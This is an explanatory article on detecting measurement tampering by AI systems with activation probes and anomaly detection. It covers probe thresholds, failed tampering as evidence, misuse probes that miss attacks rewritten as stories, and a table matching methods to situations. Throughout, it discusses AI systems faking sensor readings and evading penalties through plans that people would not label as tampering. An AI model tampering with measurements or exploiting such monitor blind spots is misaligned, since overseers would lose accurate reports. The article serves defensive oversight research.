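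Real data may not form two neat groups. Suppose real positives have an average score of 2, obvious fakes average −3 and subtle fakes average 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and half of the fakes are subtle. Two fitted curves would probably group the subtle fakes with the real positives. A threshold set to let through 5% of the lower group would then be about −1.4. It would miss 5% of the obvious fakes and 99% of the subtle ones, or about half of all fakes. The alarm would still appear to meet its 5% target if judged by the fitted curves.

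With labelled examples, a developer can instead choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary requests at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions at 2. These weights reflect how rare attacks are and how much more harm it does to block ordinary users.

### Is tampering easier to detect than other errors?

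The choice of method also depends on how structured the tampering is. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* is the broader problem of training a capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor, who may be wrong for any reason. In 2023, OpenAI researchers studied this by training strong models on weaker models' labels. Training the strong model to be more confident sometimes improved its accuracy, but no technique helped reliably.

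Roger and colleagues argue that detecting tampering may be easier than extracting arbitrary knowledge from a model, because tampering has two useful properties. Their reasons apply to weak-to-strong generalisation too.

Failed tampering can leave evidence. If someone hacks only one of two cameras, the footage won't match. A plan that fails without tampering usually just produces bad readings everywhere.

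The other is that measurements agree for different reasons in real and fake positives. Suppose an investigator understands how the predictor works on trusted cases and examines how it predicted the first measurement. In a real positive, the investigator would find the usual calculation that the diamond is there, and could infer that the other measurements will be positive too. In a fake positive, the prediction would depend on something unfamiliar, such as a rewritten report, which gives no reason to expect the other measurements to agree.

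There are several reasons for doubt. Some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. The predictor may handle untrusted cases completely differently, so the investigator's knowledge of the trusted ones doesn't help. If outsiders also try to tamper, the investigator can't tell from evidence of an attempt whether the AI system defeated them or the tampering succeeded. And no one has a definition of tampering precise enough to determine whether a given dataset has the right structure.

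Critics also doubt that a sharp line separates tampering from acceptable behaviour. If people penalise an AI system for whatever they label as tampering, it may find a plan that has the same effect but that they would not label as tampering.

The 2023 results partly fit the optimistic view, because label-free methods did best on the two datasets that contain failed tampering. But the predictors were also more accurate on those two datasets, so the experiments can't show how much the failed tampering mattered.

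Even if the structure exists, training may remove it, because a system that learns to avoid inconsistent measurements will leave fewer failed attempts at tampering to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a version of the system with weaker penalties for inconsistency and running it somewhere safe. Either approach would provide the missing examples if the artificial tampering resembles the real kind.

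The argument also assumes that the measurements are reliable when nobody interferes. This is plausible for short-term outcomes, such as how much electricity a plant generates, but less so for research whose value people can recognise only once it is finished. Even a perfect tampering detector wouldn't help with such research, because there would be no good measurement to protect.

### How developers use probes in 2026

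Google's probes show that reading activations can work in a large product, but they detect misuse rather than false measurements, and security experts labelled many of the examples. Kramár and colleagues also chose a nonlinear probe over a simple linear one. It passes the activations through a small nonlinear network, averages the results over short stretches of text and takes the highest average. Its weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 6.2% for the averaged linear probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

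Using the probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain 8% gave a lower measured error than using either alone, though the uncertainty in the error estimates was large. However, the selected probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

A developer could use the same arrangement for measurement tampering, first running a probe that takes little compute and then having investigators carefully examine the cases where the probe is uncertain. This works only if the investigators can determine the truth, and it misses cases where the probe is confidently wrong.

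Interest in reading activations is growing because models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that monitoring activations has therefore become more urgent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques in general are new, and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

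### Which method suits which situation

| Situation | Method to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| True labels exist for cases like those in use | Linear probe, checked against a small nonlinear one | May fail when the cases change |
| Only easy cases have labels, and failed tampering is common | Linear probe for evidence of tampering | Misses tampering that leaves no traces |
| Only easy cases have labels, and fake positives are common | Probing after concept erasure, alongside the probe for evidence of tampering | Gets worse as fakes become rare |
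| On labelled hard cases, a linear probe fails but a nonlinear one succeeds | Full fine-tuning or a nonlinear probe | May learn a shortcut that the linear probe could not |
| The network probably computes the truth once and uses it for every measurement | Exclusion fine-tuning, as an extra candidate | Nobody can easily confirm the assumption |
| The kinds of failure are unknown, and honest cases resemble the trusted ones | Anomaly detection, for low-stakes filtering | Flags what is unusual, not what is false |
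| Investigators can establish the truth at some cost | Cheap probe first, then investigation of uncertain cases | Misses confident mistakes |
| Probes with true labels fail, and no measurement depends on the truth in fooled cases | A better measurement, followed by retraining | The new measurement may also be open to tampering |
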